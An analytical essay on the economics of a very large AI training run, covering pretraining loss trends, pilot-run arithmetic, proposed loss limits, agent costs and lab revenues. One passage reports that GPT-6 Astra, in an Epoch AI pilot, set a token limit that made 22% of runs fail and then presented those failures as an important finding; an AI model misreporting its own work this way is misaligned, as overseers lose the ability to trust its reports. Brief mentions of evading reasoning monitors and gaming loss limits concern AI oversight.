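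The turn to large-scale RL may also have sped up progress only once. *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (2024), a long-running LessWrong thread, compared each company's best models on the Epoch AI index. The speed of OpenAI's progress roughly doubled in mid-to-late 2024 and then stayed steady, and Anthropic's did the same about a year later. People attributed Anthropic's speed-up to coding agents that helped with its research, but nostalgebraist asked why it wasn't simply large-scale RL arriving later.

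Outsiders can't settle this with what Anthropic has published. For *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, saw confidential data on how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, and METR thought much of that evidence was open to several interpretations. The difference matters for a large run because a one-time gain from RL would already be in the current models, whereas agents that speed up research could keep making each later run more productive.

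### The return to larger pretraining in 2026

OpenAI's pretraining began to improve again with GPT-5.3. By November 2026, its models had reached losses below 0.8, and Pachocki wrote that a model at about 0.76 had started to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics. At a loss of 0.76, a model typically gives the correct token a probability of 47%. GPT-6.2 Astra was far ahead of GPT-5.2, and an unreleased internal model was even further ahead.

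Developers had a good reason to return to pretraining once RL worked. Raschka (2026) explains in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* that pretraining gives a model its knowledge and post-training lets it use that knowledge, so RL has more to work with when the pretrained model is stronger. OpenAI credits GPT-6 Astra to years of research and large investments in pretraining, RL and alignment, but doesn't say how much each contributed.

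Other companies also moved to larger or more expensive models. Anthropic charged about five times as much for Claude Mythos as for its previous top model, which suggests that Mythos is around five times the size, though price is only a rough guide and Anthropic hasn't published the model's compute. Google's Gemini 4 Argon scored above the company's earlier trend, which Google credited to more compute and organisational investment, Decrypt reported in October.

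These models made it harder to judge whether a larger run is worth paying for. Astra scored 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, a test of unfamiliar puzzles, and 100% on ExploitBench, a test of cybersecurity skills, so a model trained with ten times the compute could not score noticeably higher on either. To justify a larger run, a developer now needs much harder tests, evidence from paid work, or a measure that can still improve, such as loss.

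The increase in compute was also modest, since the estimate for GPT-6 Astra is about 2.5 times the estimate for GPT-4.5. The 2026 models show that pretraining and RL can work very well together, but they are a much smaller test of scale than Nesov proposed.

### Why the loss fell faster

METR soon measured the change. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) fitted two connected straight lines to OpenAI's losses by release date, excluding the company's internal model. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, 7.1 times as fast.

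The older rate is an average over an uneven period. The loss fell by 0.08 between GPT-3.5, released in 2022, and GPT-4, released in March 2023. That is at least 0.06 a year, about three times the fitted rate. The loss then barely moved until 2026. The record therefore looks more like two periods of rapid improvement separated by a long plateau than a slow, steady trend that suddenly sped up.

This pattern fits gw's explanation that OpenAI fixed its pretraining problems and then released two years of accumulated progress at once. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, had described a model codenamed Spud as the combined result of two years of research. Spud appeared around March 2026, almost exactly when the loss began to fall faster. By then OpenAI also had much more computing power than its last successful large runs had used, so it could scale up several times in quick succession. gw estimated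 five to six months between Spud and GPT-6.2, enough time for a large run of three or four months. He didn't claim to be certain, but he thought this should be the default explanation and criticised METR for leaving it out.

Mowshowitz reads the same data as further evidence that AI progress is accelerating and will probably continue to. Pachocki also expects more progress, and thinks an avalanche of advances in pretraining, like the recent one in mathematics, could conceivably begin as soon as 2027. These readings are compatible with gw's, since AI tools could have sped up research at a company that was also working through a backlog. But they have different implications for a developer planning its next run. Once a backlog runs out, the loss should fall more slowly for the same money, whereas faster research would keep lowering the compute needed for a given result.

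Some of the change may not be real. Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, worried that the shape of the graph was an artefact of measurement. Mowshowitz doubted it, but noted that OpenAI admits its held-out dataset is small. OpenAI also changed its tokenizer, the software that divides text into tokens, between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. The newer tokenizer has a larger vocabulary and generally produces fewer tokens, so each one carries more information and is harder to predict. If it split the test code into 5% fewer tokens, GPT-4o's loss of 0.904 would equal about 0.86 on GPT-4's scale, and part of the plateau would be due to the new tokenizer. But the switch happened in 2024, so it can't explain why the loss began falling faster in 2026.

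Raschka wanted to see the same chart with training FLOP on the horizontal axis instead of dates. Anyone considering a $50 billion system would want that version too, because a chart by date can't separate the effect of larger runs from the effect of better methods.

A rough calculation gives some idea. Suppose GPT-4.5 reached 0.876 with 4 × 10^26 FLOP, and that reducible loss falls with compute at the rate in the corrected Chinchilla formula. The compute needed to reach 0.76 with the same methods depends on the irreducible loss for OpenAI's code, which nobody knows:

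| Assumed irreducible loss | Compute needed, compared with GPT-4.5 |
|---|---|
| 0.2 | 3 times |
| 0.5 | 8 times |
| 0.65 | nearly 60 times |

DeepMind measured the formula's exponent on different text, so these figures are only illustrative. Still, GPT-6 Astra's estimated compute is just 2.5 times that of GPT-4.5. Unless the irreducible loss is very low, or the model at 0.76 took far more compute than any outside estimate for a released model, better methods account for much of the improvement, and a developer shouldn't credit all of it to larger runs.

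The faster fall in loss hasn't produced an equally fast rise in ability. OpenAI's losses break from their trend in 2026, but two capability indexes, ECI and MCI, don't. In a research note on 5 December, described in Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), METR's researchers suggested that this may be because models differ in how well they use extra output tokens. Loss measures immediate predictions, while many capability tests let a model write out long chains of reasoning, so a model could get much better at prediction without improving as much on those tests. METR presented this as a hypothesis and had reviewed the note less thoroughly than its usual reports.

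On 4 December, Kaplan responded to Pachocki's loss curve by publishing Anthropic's own, which also falls over time. Each company measures loss on its own code, so outsiders can compare the curves' slopes but not their loss values. Kaplan called loss an excellent research tool, useful for forecasting how strong a model will be after pretraining. But he warned that it shows none of the gains from RL, and that a developer can shift it by changing the training recipe or the format of the evaluation.

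### When a pilot run is worth its price

The GPT-4.5 episode shows that a smaller run can mislead a developer about a larger one. A pilot run also costs money and delays the final model, so a developer should sometimes skip it. An example with invented numbers shows when skipping it makes sense.

Suppose a large run costs $3 billion, and the developer puts its chance of success at 50%. The model earns $7 billion after the cost of serving customers if the run succeeds, and nothing if it fails. The developer could first pay $0.3 billion for a pilot a tenth as large. The pilot gives a good result 90% of the time when the large run would succeed, and 20% of the time when it would fail.

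Without the pilot, the large run is worth this much on average:

0.5 × $7 billion − $3 billion = $0.5 billion

With the pilot, the developer goes ahead only after a good result. There is a 45% chance of a good result followed by success and a 10% chance of a good result followed by failure, so it pays for the large run 55% of the time:

0.45 × $7 billion − 0.55 × $3 billion − $0.3 billion = $1.2 billion

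The pilot is worth $0.7 billion more than it costs, because it prevents most of the failures. The answer changes with the assumptions, and each row below changes only the one it names:

| Situation (all numbers invented) | Value without a pilot | Value with a pilot | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% chance of success | $0.5 billion | $1.2 billion | Run the pilot |
| 30% chance of success | $0 (cancel the run) | $0.4 billion | Run the pilot |
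| 90% chance of success | $3.3 billion | $3.0 billion | Skip it |
| Weak pilot: good results 60% of the time before a success and 50% before a failure | $0.5 billion | $0.2 billion | Skip it |
| Pilot's delay cuts the final model's earnings by 30% | $0.5 billion | $0.3 billion | Skip it |

A pilot is worth paying for only if a bad result would change the decision. The large run breaks even at a 43% chance of success. A developer that starts at 90% would still see a 53% chance after a bad pilot and should go ahead, so it gains nothing by running one. A weak pilot is also not worth paying for, since a bad result lowers the chance only from 50% to 44%, which is still above break-even.

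At a 30% chance of success, the developer would reject the large run outright, but the pilot makes the project worth pursuing. A pilot for an expensive system is probably most useful in this case, because a sceptical company can learn more for a tenth of the price.

Delay matters because rivals may release a comparable model first. In the 50% case, the pilot stops being worthwhile if the delay reduces the final model's earnings by more than about 22%. A developer can offset some of that loss by selling the pilot model. If the sales cover the pilot's $0.3 billion cost, the only remaining drawback is the delay.

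The choices depend on the ratios between the sums, so they would be the same for a $50 billion run with a $5 billion pilot and proportionally larger earnings. It is hard to know how reliable the pilot is. GPT-4.5 would have been a poor pilot for the runs of 2026 if OpenAI had judged it only by its sales or its index score, because it lacked the RL that the later models had.

### Safety as a condition for going ahead

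Safety concerns, as well as weak commercial results, can hold up a larger run. On 6 September 2026, three days after OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, Pachocki, the company's chief scientist, wrote that "no lab has solved alignment and monitoring to a sufficient degree" to keep scaling responsibly at maximum speed for much longer. In the essay, which The Next Web reported in *OpenAI’s chief scientist says no lab should keep scaling at maximum speed*, he also said he hoped voluntary slowdowns would become common until companies agreed on shared safety standards.

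At the end of November, Dario Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, to January 2027, to improve security and alignment. The company postponed the run despite having many commercial reasons to start it.

In the invented example, a safety problem that prevents release has the same effect as a failed run, because the developer has spent the $3 billion and has nothing to sell. With a 50% chance of technical success and no pilot, the run loses money on average if the chance that a successful model can be released is below 86%. With the pilot, that threshold drops to 62%. So a company that doubts whether it can control its next model has a financial reason, as well as a safety reason, to find out before training it.

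If a model would earn money for a year before a rival's replaced it, a six-week delay costs the company about an eighth of those earnings. The loss is smaller if rivals also wait, because the model stays competitive for longer. Companies therefore have a reason to prefer shared limits to pausing alone.

Pachocki proposed such limits in his November post. Developers would agree not to cross certain levels of loss and other measurements until they reached a specified milestone in understanding and monitoring AI, such as a successor to the monitors that read a model's written reasoning. He expected further transformative abilities at losses of about 0.68 to 0.70, though he did not know what they would be. He also warned that current methods of checking a model's alignment would work less well at those losses. At the rate METR measured for 2026, OpenAI would need five or six months to reach that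 range from 0.76.

The most obvious objection is that training losses aren't comparable between companies. Davidmanheim (2026) points out in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* that Anthropic's models use many more tokens per word than OpenAI's, so each token is easier to predict. If Anthropic's tokenizer produced 30% more tokens from the same text, a model equal to OpenAI's at 0.76 would score about 0.58 and appear to have passed the limit already. OpenAI staff replied that they weren't making a specific proposal and that the adjustment was easy. They are right about the arithmetic, since developers could measure loss per character on a shared set of text. Davidmanheim's complaint was that other companies shouldn't have to argue for a correction to make the rule fair.

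Gaming the measure is a harder problem. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, say a developer could surely build an extremely capable model that never used the letter Z. Such a model would predict ordinary text badly, so it could stay within a loss limit while being as dangerous as one that exceeded it. Davidmanheim still thought loss was harder to game than most alternatives. Inspectors could probably detect deliberate cheating by testing the model on several kinds of text, but they would need more access than developers now give outsiders.

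Kaplan worried most that companies obeying the limit, if they couldn't improve pretraining, would put more effort into RL, which he thought could be more dangerous. o3 gained 22 index points over GPT-4o with almost no change in loss, which shows how much models could still improve under the limit. Kaplan wants developers to track several things together, including overall ability, how well models evade monitoring and how much AI speeds up AI research. He also offered to share data with OpenAI and others.

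As Lorica notes, companies could also use a pause to find better training methods and then advance quickly once it ended. Larsen and colleagues concluded that a loss limit would be good but less effective than other ways of slowing progress. Zach Stein-Perlman, who favours limits on AI research as well as on finished models, said in a reply to Davidmanheim that he preferred a cap on compute.

A strict compute cap could forbid a training run on a $50 billion system. A loss limit would let a developer build the system and train on it, but as algorithms improved, the model would reach the limit with less and less pretraining compute. The developer would then have a strong incentive to use the remaining capacity for RL, which the limit doesn't cover.

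## Agents as evidence that larger models will pay

A developer that considers a larger run safe enough still has to believe that customers will pay for the resulting model. Agents provide better evidence of this than chatbots do, because the work they finish already has a price. A company can count the bugs an agent fixed and compare the agent's bill with what an engineer would have cost. It can't easily do the same for advice from a chatbot.

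Agents also use far more inference than chat. Suppose a chat question and its answer total 2,000 tokens. If an agent takes 100 steps to fix a bug and rereads 30,000 tokens of code and notes at each step, it processes 3 million tokens. Developers charge less for text a model has recently read, but the job still costs far more than the chat reply, so a customer who switches from chat to agents can bring in much more revenue.

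OpenAI's own staff made that switch early. OpenAI reported that from November 2025 to June 2026, median use of its coding agent, Codex, rose 56-fold in the research department, 32-fold in customer support and 13-fold in legal. The average lawyer or recruiter at the company now generates over 85% of their output tokens in Codex.

### The jobs Nesov named in 2024

Nesov's two examples of useful agents in 2024 were one that turns the discussion of a bug or feature into a code change and one that repairs a failing build. SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software faults, measures something very close to the first. OpenAI's o3 solved about 70% of the faults. In November 2025 the company's newest coding model scored 77.9%, according to the blog of Simon Willison, a programmer who has collected accounts of coding agents from that period.

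Many programmers noticed a sudden improvement at about that time. The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy wrote in February 2026 that "coding agents basically didn't work before December and basically work since", though he noted a number of exceptions. Paul Ford, who used to run a software consultancy, rebuilt his personal website with Anthropic's coding agent and said he would have paid $25,000 for the work. He also did a data conversion for a friend, for which he said he would once have charged $350,000. His subscription cost $200 a month.

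Nesov's second example is harder to measure, but agents do similar work inside OpenAI. The company's *Research acceleration* (6 September 2026) reports that staff find agents excellent at troubleshooting its research infrastructure. Several teams used to hold office hours to help researchers with failing experiments. Attendance has dropped, and one team has stopped holding them.

By mid-2026, engineers were giving agents much larger jobs. In *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (July 2026), Jarred Sumner described how he moved Bun, a tool for running JavaScript programs, to the programming language Rust. Bun had about 535,000 lines of code, and the move took 11 days with one engineer supervising Claude. Engineer's Codex reported in November that GitHub had rebuilt the software behind its Copilot agent as more than 800,000 lines of code in about three and a half months. One engineer did most of the work,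 with a team's support. He put the AI bill at about $120,000 and estimated that the project would once have taken a whole team a year or two.

If that team had five engineers who each cost $250,000 a year, a year of its work would have cost $1.25 million. The AI bill plus the lead engineer's pay for three and a half months comes to about $190,000, or 15% of the team's cost, not counting the colleagues who helped. In both projects, the old program showed exactly what the new one should do, which is an unusual advantage. Anthropic owns Bun and GitHub sells coding agents, so both companies had a reason to publicise a success.

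METR measures the length of tasks that agents can do. It times skilled people on a set of tasks, gives the same tasks to a model, and finds the length at which the model succeeds half the time. For Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, that length was 4 hours and 50 minutes, according to AXRP's *David Rein on METR Time Horizons* (2026). This is the time people need; the agent may be much faster. *METR Time Horizons*, an analysis from early 2026, estimated that this length was growing about tenfold a year, up from about threefold before 2024. It forecast that growth would slow in 2026 or 2027, once RL took up a sizable share of compute spending.

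Agents have therefore passed the test as Nesov described it. The evidence is more mixed on his other question, whether they would become useful enough to pay for much larger systems.

### From benchmark scores to profits

Benchmarks show what agents can do when the task is clear and software can check the answer. In November, METR added much longer and more open-ended tasks to its set. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) found in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that these abilities were also getting harder to measure. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), some abilities were still growing exponentially, but models remained weaker at tasks that require judgement. METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of the evaluations useful.

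Tests on real work are closer to what an employer pays for. Epoch AI gave six models 11 tasks from its own work, such as designing graphics, writing short research reports and planning experiments. Each model got its own workspace, about the same background information as a new employee, and one attempt at each task with no human help (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*).

*We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reported that the best two agents, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the requirements that Epoch AI sets for its employees. Their work on every task would still have gone back for revision if an employee had submitted it, so 65% is not the share of staff they could replace. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set the token limit so low that 22% of the runs returned no answer, then presented those failures as an important finding about the models.

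In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) retested the latest releases in November and found that still none met the employee standard.

The Remote Labor Index, which uses freelance projects in fields such as architecture, video and data analysis, shows faster progress from a lower base. *Import AI 464* (Clark, 2026) reports that the best agent completed 2.5% of the projects to a professional standard in October 2025 and 16.1% in July 2026. The leader, Fable 5, hadn't attempted every project, but it would still have scored 14.6% if it had failed the rest, The Decoder reported. Some failures are hard to spot. For example, GPT-5.5 made an attractive picture of a building with an image generator, but the 3D model the client had asked for was still flawed.

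These tests understate the value of agents because a partly finished job can save an employee time, but they can also overstate it because somebody has to find the mistakes.

Customers' spending shows that they consider agents worth the price, at least for now. Willison wrote in 2026 that companies were surprised by how much their staff's use of AI cost, and he took this as a sign that Anthropic and OpenAI had found products people want. Revenue at both labs has also grown quickly. But some of this spending is experimental, and staff can run up large bills before their employer knows what it gained.

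Spending also measures what the developer earns, which can be far less than the customer gains. Ford valued two projects at $375,000 in total and paid $200 a month. A developer can't use the difference to pay for a training run, and competition makes it hard to raise the price.

The profits of ordinary companies are the least encouraging evidence. McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026*, a survey published in August, found that the share of companies reporting any effect of AI on operating profit was flat at 37%. Coding agents had been working well for less than a year by then, and large companies change slowly. The share also doesn't reflect the size of the gains, which could have grown at companies that already had them. Still, if agents were transforming most businesses, the share should have risen.

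Companies could be spending heavily on AI with no overall effect on profits if software companies account for most of the spending, or if companies pass their savings on to customers. Neither explanation should give much reassurance to a developer planning a $50 billion system, who would need agents to spread well beyond programming. Companies that see no effect on their profits also have little reason to keep raising their AI budgets.

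### Why long tasks can cost too much

Even a good agent may be uneconomic on long tasks. Toby Ord proposed in 2025 that agents' success falls with the length of the task in the same way that a radioactive material decays. If an agent has a constant risk of making a fatal mistake in each hour's worth of work, its chance of success is

chance of success = 0.5^(t ÷ h)

where t is the time a person would need and h is the half-life, the task length at which the agent succeeds half the time. METR's measure gives h directly. An agent with a half-life of five hours succeeds at 50% of five-hour tasks, 25% of ten-hour tasks and only 6% of twenty-hour tasks.

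The customer pays for the failures as well. Let c be the cost of one attempt for each hour that the task would take a person, including the time someone spends checking the result. Then

cost per success = t × c × 2^(t ÷ h)

Suppose an engineer costs $150 an hour. For each hour of the engineer's work it replaces, the agent uses $20 of inference and takes 12 minutes to check, which costs another $30. So c is $50, a third of the engineer's rate. (These figures are invented, but the half-life of five hours in the table is close to METR's result for Claude Opus 4.5.)

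| Task length | Engineer's cost | Agent's cost per success, half-life 5 hours | Agent's cost per success, half-life 20 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | $150 | $57 | $52 |
| 4 hours | $600 | $350 | $230 |
| 8 hours | $1,200 | $1,210 | $530 |
| 16 hours | $2,400 | $7,350 | $1,390 |
| 40 hours | $6,000 | $512,000 | $8,000 |

The agent with the shorter half-life costs much less than the engineer for an hour's work, about the same for a day's work and far more for a week's. The break-even length is the half-life multiplied by log₂(w ÷ c), where w is the engineer's hourly cost. Here that is 1.58 half-lives, or 7.9 hours.

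Cheaper inference raises the break-even length much less than a longer half-life does. If inference became 13 times cheaper, the break-even length would rise only from 7.9 hours to about 11, because checking would then make up 95% of the cost of each attempt. Quadrupling the half-life would raise it to 32 hours. A customer with long tasks should therefore value a more reliable model far more than a cheaper one. This is a good argument for a larger training run if the extra compute makes the model more reliable.

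Assuming a constant risk of failure is probably too pessimistic. Gus Hamilton reanalysed METR's data and found that an agent's risk of failure may fall during a task, because an agent that has completed the early steps is more likely to be on the right track. Ord says Hamilton is probably right. With a typical value from Hamilton's analysis, the 40-hour task costs about $39,000 instead of $512,000. That is still more than six times the engineer's price, and the break-even length rises only to 9.7 hours.

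### What agents cost in practice

Real costs don't seem to have followed the steep part of the curve, partly because half-lives have grown. METR first estimated that task lengths doubled every seven months, but the tenfold yearly growth reported in early 2026 implies a doubling time of just under four months. If task lengths kept doubling every four months after Claude Opus 4.5, the best agents of late November 2026 would have a half-life of about 39 hours, and the break-even length in the example would be about 61 hours. This is only an extrapolation, and it applies to tasks that software can check.

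Redwood Research's *Most recent progress probably isn't from unsustainable inference scaling* disputes the idea that developers achieved these longer tasks by spending ever more on each attempt. One reader suggested comparing how fast inference costs and task lengths double. If both double every four months, the agent's cost per hour of equivalent human work stays the same, so it remains just as competitive with wages. It becomes less competitive only if costs grow faster than task lengths.

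Other price data support this. The cost of achieving a fixed level of AI performance has fallen about 13-fold a year over the past three years, according to research by David Roodman and Luke Emberson, summarised by Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*. Newer models can also be quicker. In OpenAI's simulations with OSWorld 2.0, a test of computer use, GPT-6 Astra scored 72.6% at about 40 minutes per task, while the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol scored 65.7% at about 75 minutes. The quicker model isn't necessarily cheaper, since it may cost more per token. For some AI engineering jobs, the newsletter Latent Space compared $100 for two days of GPT-6 with $200 to $1,000 a day for a person.

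The half-life model does not apply to the large rewrites. A year's work for five engineers is about 10,000 hours, so even with a half-life of 39 hours, an agent would have practically no chance of finishing such a project in a single unchecked attempt. GitHub's engineer finished his because he could divide the work, test each piece and have the agent redo whatever failed.

Dividing the work also lowers the cost in the example. With a half-life of five hours, one 16-hour task costs $7,350, while four separate 4-hour tasks cost $1,390 in total. But someone has to plan the pieces and fit them together, and a bad early decision can spoil all of them. Tests help a great deal because they find mistakes quickly and at almost no cost. Shopify's chief executive, Tobias Lütke, used an agent to speed up a 20-year-old piece of the company's software. The agent ran about 120 experiments against 974 existing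 tests and made the software 53% faster on its benchmarks.

The objection is therefore strongest for work that is hard to divide or check, such as designing a product or choosing a research direction. METR and Epoch AI also found agents weakest at tasks like these.

### The developer as its own customer

A developer can also use its agents to build the next model. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published on 18 November, follows up the September post with the same main title. It reports that in October, agents working without help completed an estimated 46% of the research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. They succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs but only 25% of those that involved writing the code that serves models.

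OpenAI's median researcher used $2,400 of AI a day in October, at the prices OpenAI charges customers. Some used up to $23,000 a day, according to *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026). The investor Tunguz read the median as $14 a day in late March, and it passed $600 by mid-August. This fits the trend in Emberson's *Coding-agent use at OpenAI is doubling roughly every month*. The trend can't last long, since a year of monthly doublings would take the median to almost $10 million a day.

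At $2,400 a day, 250 working days come to $600,000 a year, enough to employ another well-paid researcher. That suggests OpenAI finds the agents very useful, but it is weaker evidence than a customer's payment, because OpenAI's staff don't pay the bill and the chips cost the company less than the list price. Still, the agents use chips that researchers could use for something else. When OpenAI tightened security around GPT-6 Astra in August, RL work on models of that class used 59% less computing power the following week, and work on other models took up about 85% of the freed computing power.

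Internal use could justify a training run that outside sales don't. Suppose a developer spends $30 billion a year on research compute, and spends $3 billion training a new model on a $50 billion system. If agents using the model reduce the compute needed for the same research by 15%, they save $4.5 billion a year. After paying $1 billion to run the agents, the developer recovers the cost of the run in about ten months, even if it never sells the model.

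The argument is much weaker for a run that costs $50 billion. Even if agents eliminated all research spending, they would save only $30 billion a year. To justify the run, a developer would have to expect its research spending to grow substantially, or expect faster research to bring in enough extra revenue from later models.

Agents may already be speeding up research that much. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast in October 2026 as it had before, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. From this, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculated in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that AI alone was speeding up progress by a factor of about 1.7, which would fit a year of research into seven months.

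Outsiders can't see the redacted evidence behind this estimate, and the public evidence is weaker. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) accepts METR's conclusion but points out that someone looking only at released models could see a single jump at Claude Mythos and no other change in pace. The acceleration becomes clear only when the comparison includes unreleased models.

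People still do the parts of the research that matter most for a large run. OpenAI's September post says that people set priorities and decide which ideas to scale up, and that very little of what its agents write is high-level planning. Over half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours needed at least one human intervention.

*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) tested whether agents could invent a training method as good as one that human researchers had recently published, in which a model learns from its own mistakes. The agents hadn't seen the published method. Their best attempts achieved 15% of its improvement, despite using thousands of dollars' worth of chip time. So agents can speed up an existing research programme, but a developer shouldn't yet count on them to find the ideas that would make a $50 billion system worthwhile.

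### Whether a larger model would earn more

The success of current agents could mean that customers want better ones, or that the ones they have are good enough. The half-life example suggests that the answer depends on the job. For a one-hour task, quadrupling the half-life saves the customer only $5, so few customers would pay much more for a larger model. For a 16-hour task that can't be split up, inference for the agent with the longer half-life could be priced 2.8 times as high and the agent would still match the engineer's price. The agent with the shorter half-life would be far too expensive at any realistic inference price.

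But if the customer can divide the 16-hour task into four parts, the present agent can do it for $1,390, the same as the better agent at the same hourly price. The better model's developer can then charge extra only for saving the customer the trouble of dividing the work. The software projects that agents do best are often the easiest to divide and test, so success on them is weaker evidence for a larger run than it appears.

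The Remote Labor Index offers some evidence that larger models do more paid work. Fable 5, from Anthropic's largest class of models, completed 16.1% of the projects, while Opus 4.8, from the class below, completed 8.3%. The two also differ in training, so size may not explain the whole gap. Smaller models can also catch up quickly. By October, Opus 5.5 scored 169 on Epoch AI's capability index and Fable 5.1 scored 166, according to Mantell and Stewart. A developer that pays for a much larger model may have only a few months before a smaller one, perhaps its own, can do the same work for less.

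Relying on present models is risky for the developer as well. If the cost of a given level of performance keeps falling 13-fold a year and competitors pass the savings on, work that earns $100 today will earn about $8 in a year. The developer would need 13 times as much of that work to keep the same revenue. There will be plenty of chips to do it. According to Stewart, the AI chips shipped through 2027 could run 30 million to 170 million frontier agents at once, working as many hours as 140 million to 720 million full-time employees. It is unknown whether there will be enough demand for them.

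A larger model is most likely to pay for itself if it can do valuable work that present models can't do at any price. Epoch AI's tests show that such work exists, but much of it depends on judgement, which is hard to train with RL because software can't easily check the result. An improvement may also become valuable suddenly. For example, Epoch AI removed a basic charting task from its test because Fable 5.1 could usually produce an acceptable chart on the first try, and Epoch AI now partly automates that step in its daily work.

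## How much revenue a $50 billion run would need

A training run pays for itself if the model earns enough, before a newer one takes its place, to cover what the developer spent to create it:

revenue due to the model × contribution margin ≥ run cost + share of other research compute

Revenue here means all the money the model brings in while it is on sale. The contribution margin is the share of revenue left after the developer pays to serve customers. The last term is the model's share of what the developer also spends on experiments, synthetic data and failed attempts.

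If a training run itself costs $50 billion, its model must bring in $50 billion ÷ 0.6, or about $83 billion, to cover that cost at a 60% margin, not counting other research. If the model sells for 12 months, that is about $83 billion a year. A run on a $50 billion system costs only about $3 billion, so its model needs about $5 billion in revenue.

The cost of other research raises these figures a great deal. Each dollar spent on the final run comes with three dollars of other research if final runs take a quarter of research compute, or nine if they take a tenth. The table gives the annual revenue, in billions of dollars, that a model would need while it is on sale, with figures for the $3 billion run in brackets.

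| Margin and selling life | Run cost alone | Final runs are 25% of research compute | Final runs are 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60%, 12 months | 83 (5) | 333 (20) | 833 (50) |
| 75%, 12 months | 67 (4) | 267 (16) | 667 (40) |
| 40%, 12 months | 125 (7.5) | 500 (30) | 1,250 (75) |
| 60%, 24 months | 42 (2.5) | 167 (10) | 417 (25) |
| 60%, 6 months | 167 (10) | 667 (40) | 1,667 (100) |

Denain and Wu's estimates of the final-run share, about 10% to 23%, come from companies that spent at most $5 billion a year on research compute. A run a hundred times larger doesn't necessarily need a hundred times as much experimenting. A series of pilot runs would add only 11% to the cost, raising the revenue needed from $83 billion to about $93 billion. But a developer also needs experiments to find the methods it pilots, and some of those have to be large to be informative. For a $50 billion run, revenue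 of $333 billion a year seems a reasonable pessimistic figure. The 10% column assumes $500 billion of research compute for a single model, which is hard to imagine any company paying for.

### What Anthropic earns

Anthropic's revenue was $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, up from $11.6 billion the quarter before and $1.4 billion a year earlier (Nolan 2026, *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*). That is an annual rate of $68 billion, which would fall short of the $83 billion even if a single model had earned all of it. The annual rate is more than three times the $20 billion that a $3 billion run needs when final runs are a quarter of research compute.

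Anthropic also reported a net loss of $23.3 billion for the quarter, but most of it arose because investors thought the company was worth more, so it is almost no indication of whether Anthropic's models make money. *Anthropic第三季度营收170亿美元* (2026), from the Chinese financial site 财经网, attributes $21.9 billion of the loss to changes in the value of convertible notes and other financial instruments. A convertible note is a loan that the lender can exchange for shares. When the shares rise in value, so does the note, and the company has to record the increase as a cost even though it pays out no cash.

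The business itself had an operating loss of $567 million in the third quarter, after an operating profit of $974 million in the second. The loss included a $2 billion charge for matching employees' charitable donations. Excluding that charge and the cost of paying staff in shares, Anthropic made $2.5 billion, or 15% of revenue. That was after paying for the quarter's research compute, so it is good evidence that training pays at the present scale. But Anthropic's largest runs probably cost hundreds of millions of dollars at most, about a hundredth of $50 billion.

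The 60% margin may be optimistic. Before Anthropic's filing, PitchBook, a firm that publishes data on private companies, estimated that Anthropic's gross margin was about 44% in the second quarter. At that margin, the $50 billion run needs $114 billion in revenue a year. Compute took 58% of Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter, but that includes both serving customers and training. If all of that spending had gone on serving customers, 42% of revenue would have been left. If a third of it had gone on training, 61% of revenue would have been left after paying for the compute used to serve customers.

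The margin also has to cover salaries, sales and other costs. Apart from compute and the donations, Anthropic spent about $5.7 billion in the quarter, a third of its revenue. If all of that came out of a 60% margin, only about 27% of revenue would remain for training, and the $50 billion run would need nearly $190 billion in annual revenue. That estimate is too high for a growing company, since revenue can double without the staff doubling, and some of the $5.7 billion may already count as a cost of serving customers. Still, a company that only just met the break-even condition would lose money.

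### What OpenAI earns

OpenAI ended November with annualised revenue of about $50 billion, according to a Wall Street Journal report that Forlini (2026) described in *OpenAI’s revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating after GPT-6.2’s disappointing debut*. That was about the same as two months earlier and 20% below the company's target. Annualised revenue is revenue from a recent period, sometimes as short as a day, scaled up to a full year. OpenAI declined to tell Forlini how it calculates the figure.

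Actual revenue for the third quarter was lower. *OpenAI被困在增长里* (2026), from the Chinese business site 虎嗅, puts OpenAI's revenue at about $10 billion and Anthropic's at 1.7 times that. *OpenAI's Revenue Is Flattening Out Right When It Desperately Needs Growth* (Landymore, 2026) puts OpenAI's operating loss for the last quarter at $13.5 billion. If both figures for OpenAI are for the same three months, it spent about $2.35 for every dollar it earned. That is slightly less than the $2.60 it spent per dollar earned in 2025, based on the revenue of $13.07 billion and costs of $34 billion in *Anthropic, Adding It Up*.

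OpenAI expects to use up $45 billion of cash in 2026, 80% more than it forecast at the start of the year, and another $40 billion in 2027. A source told Forlini that the company had $130 billion on its balance sheet, enough for about three years at that pace. OpenAI could therefore pay for a $50 billion run before earning anything from it, but the run would use up more than a year's worth of that reserve.

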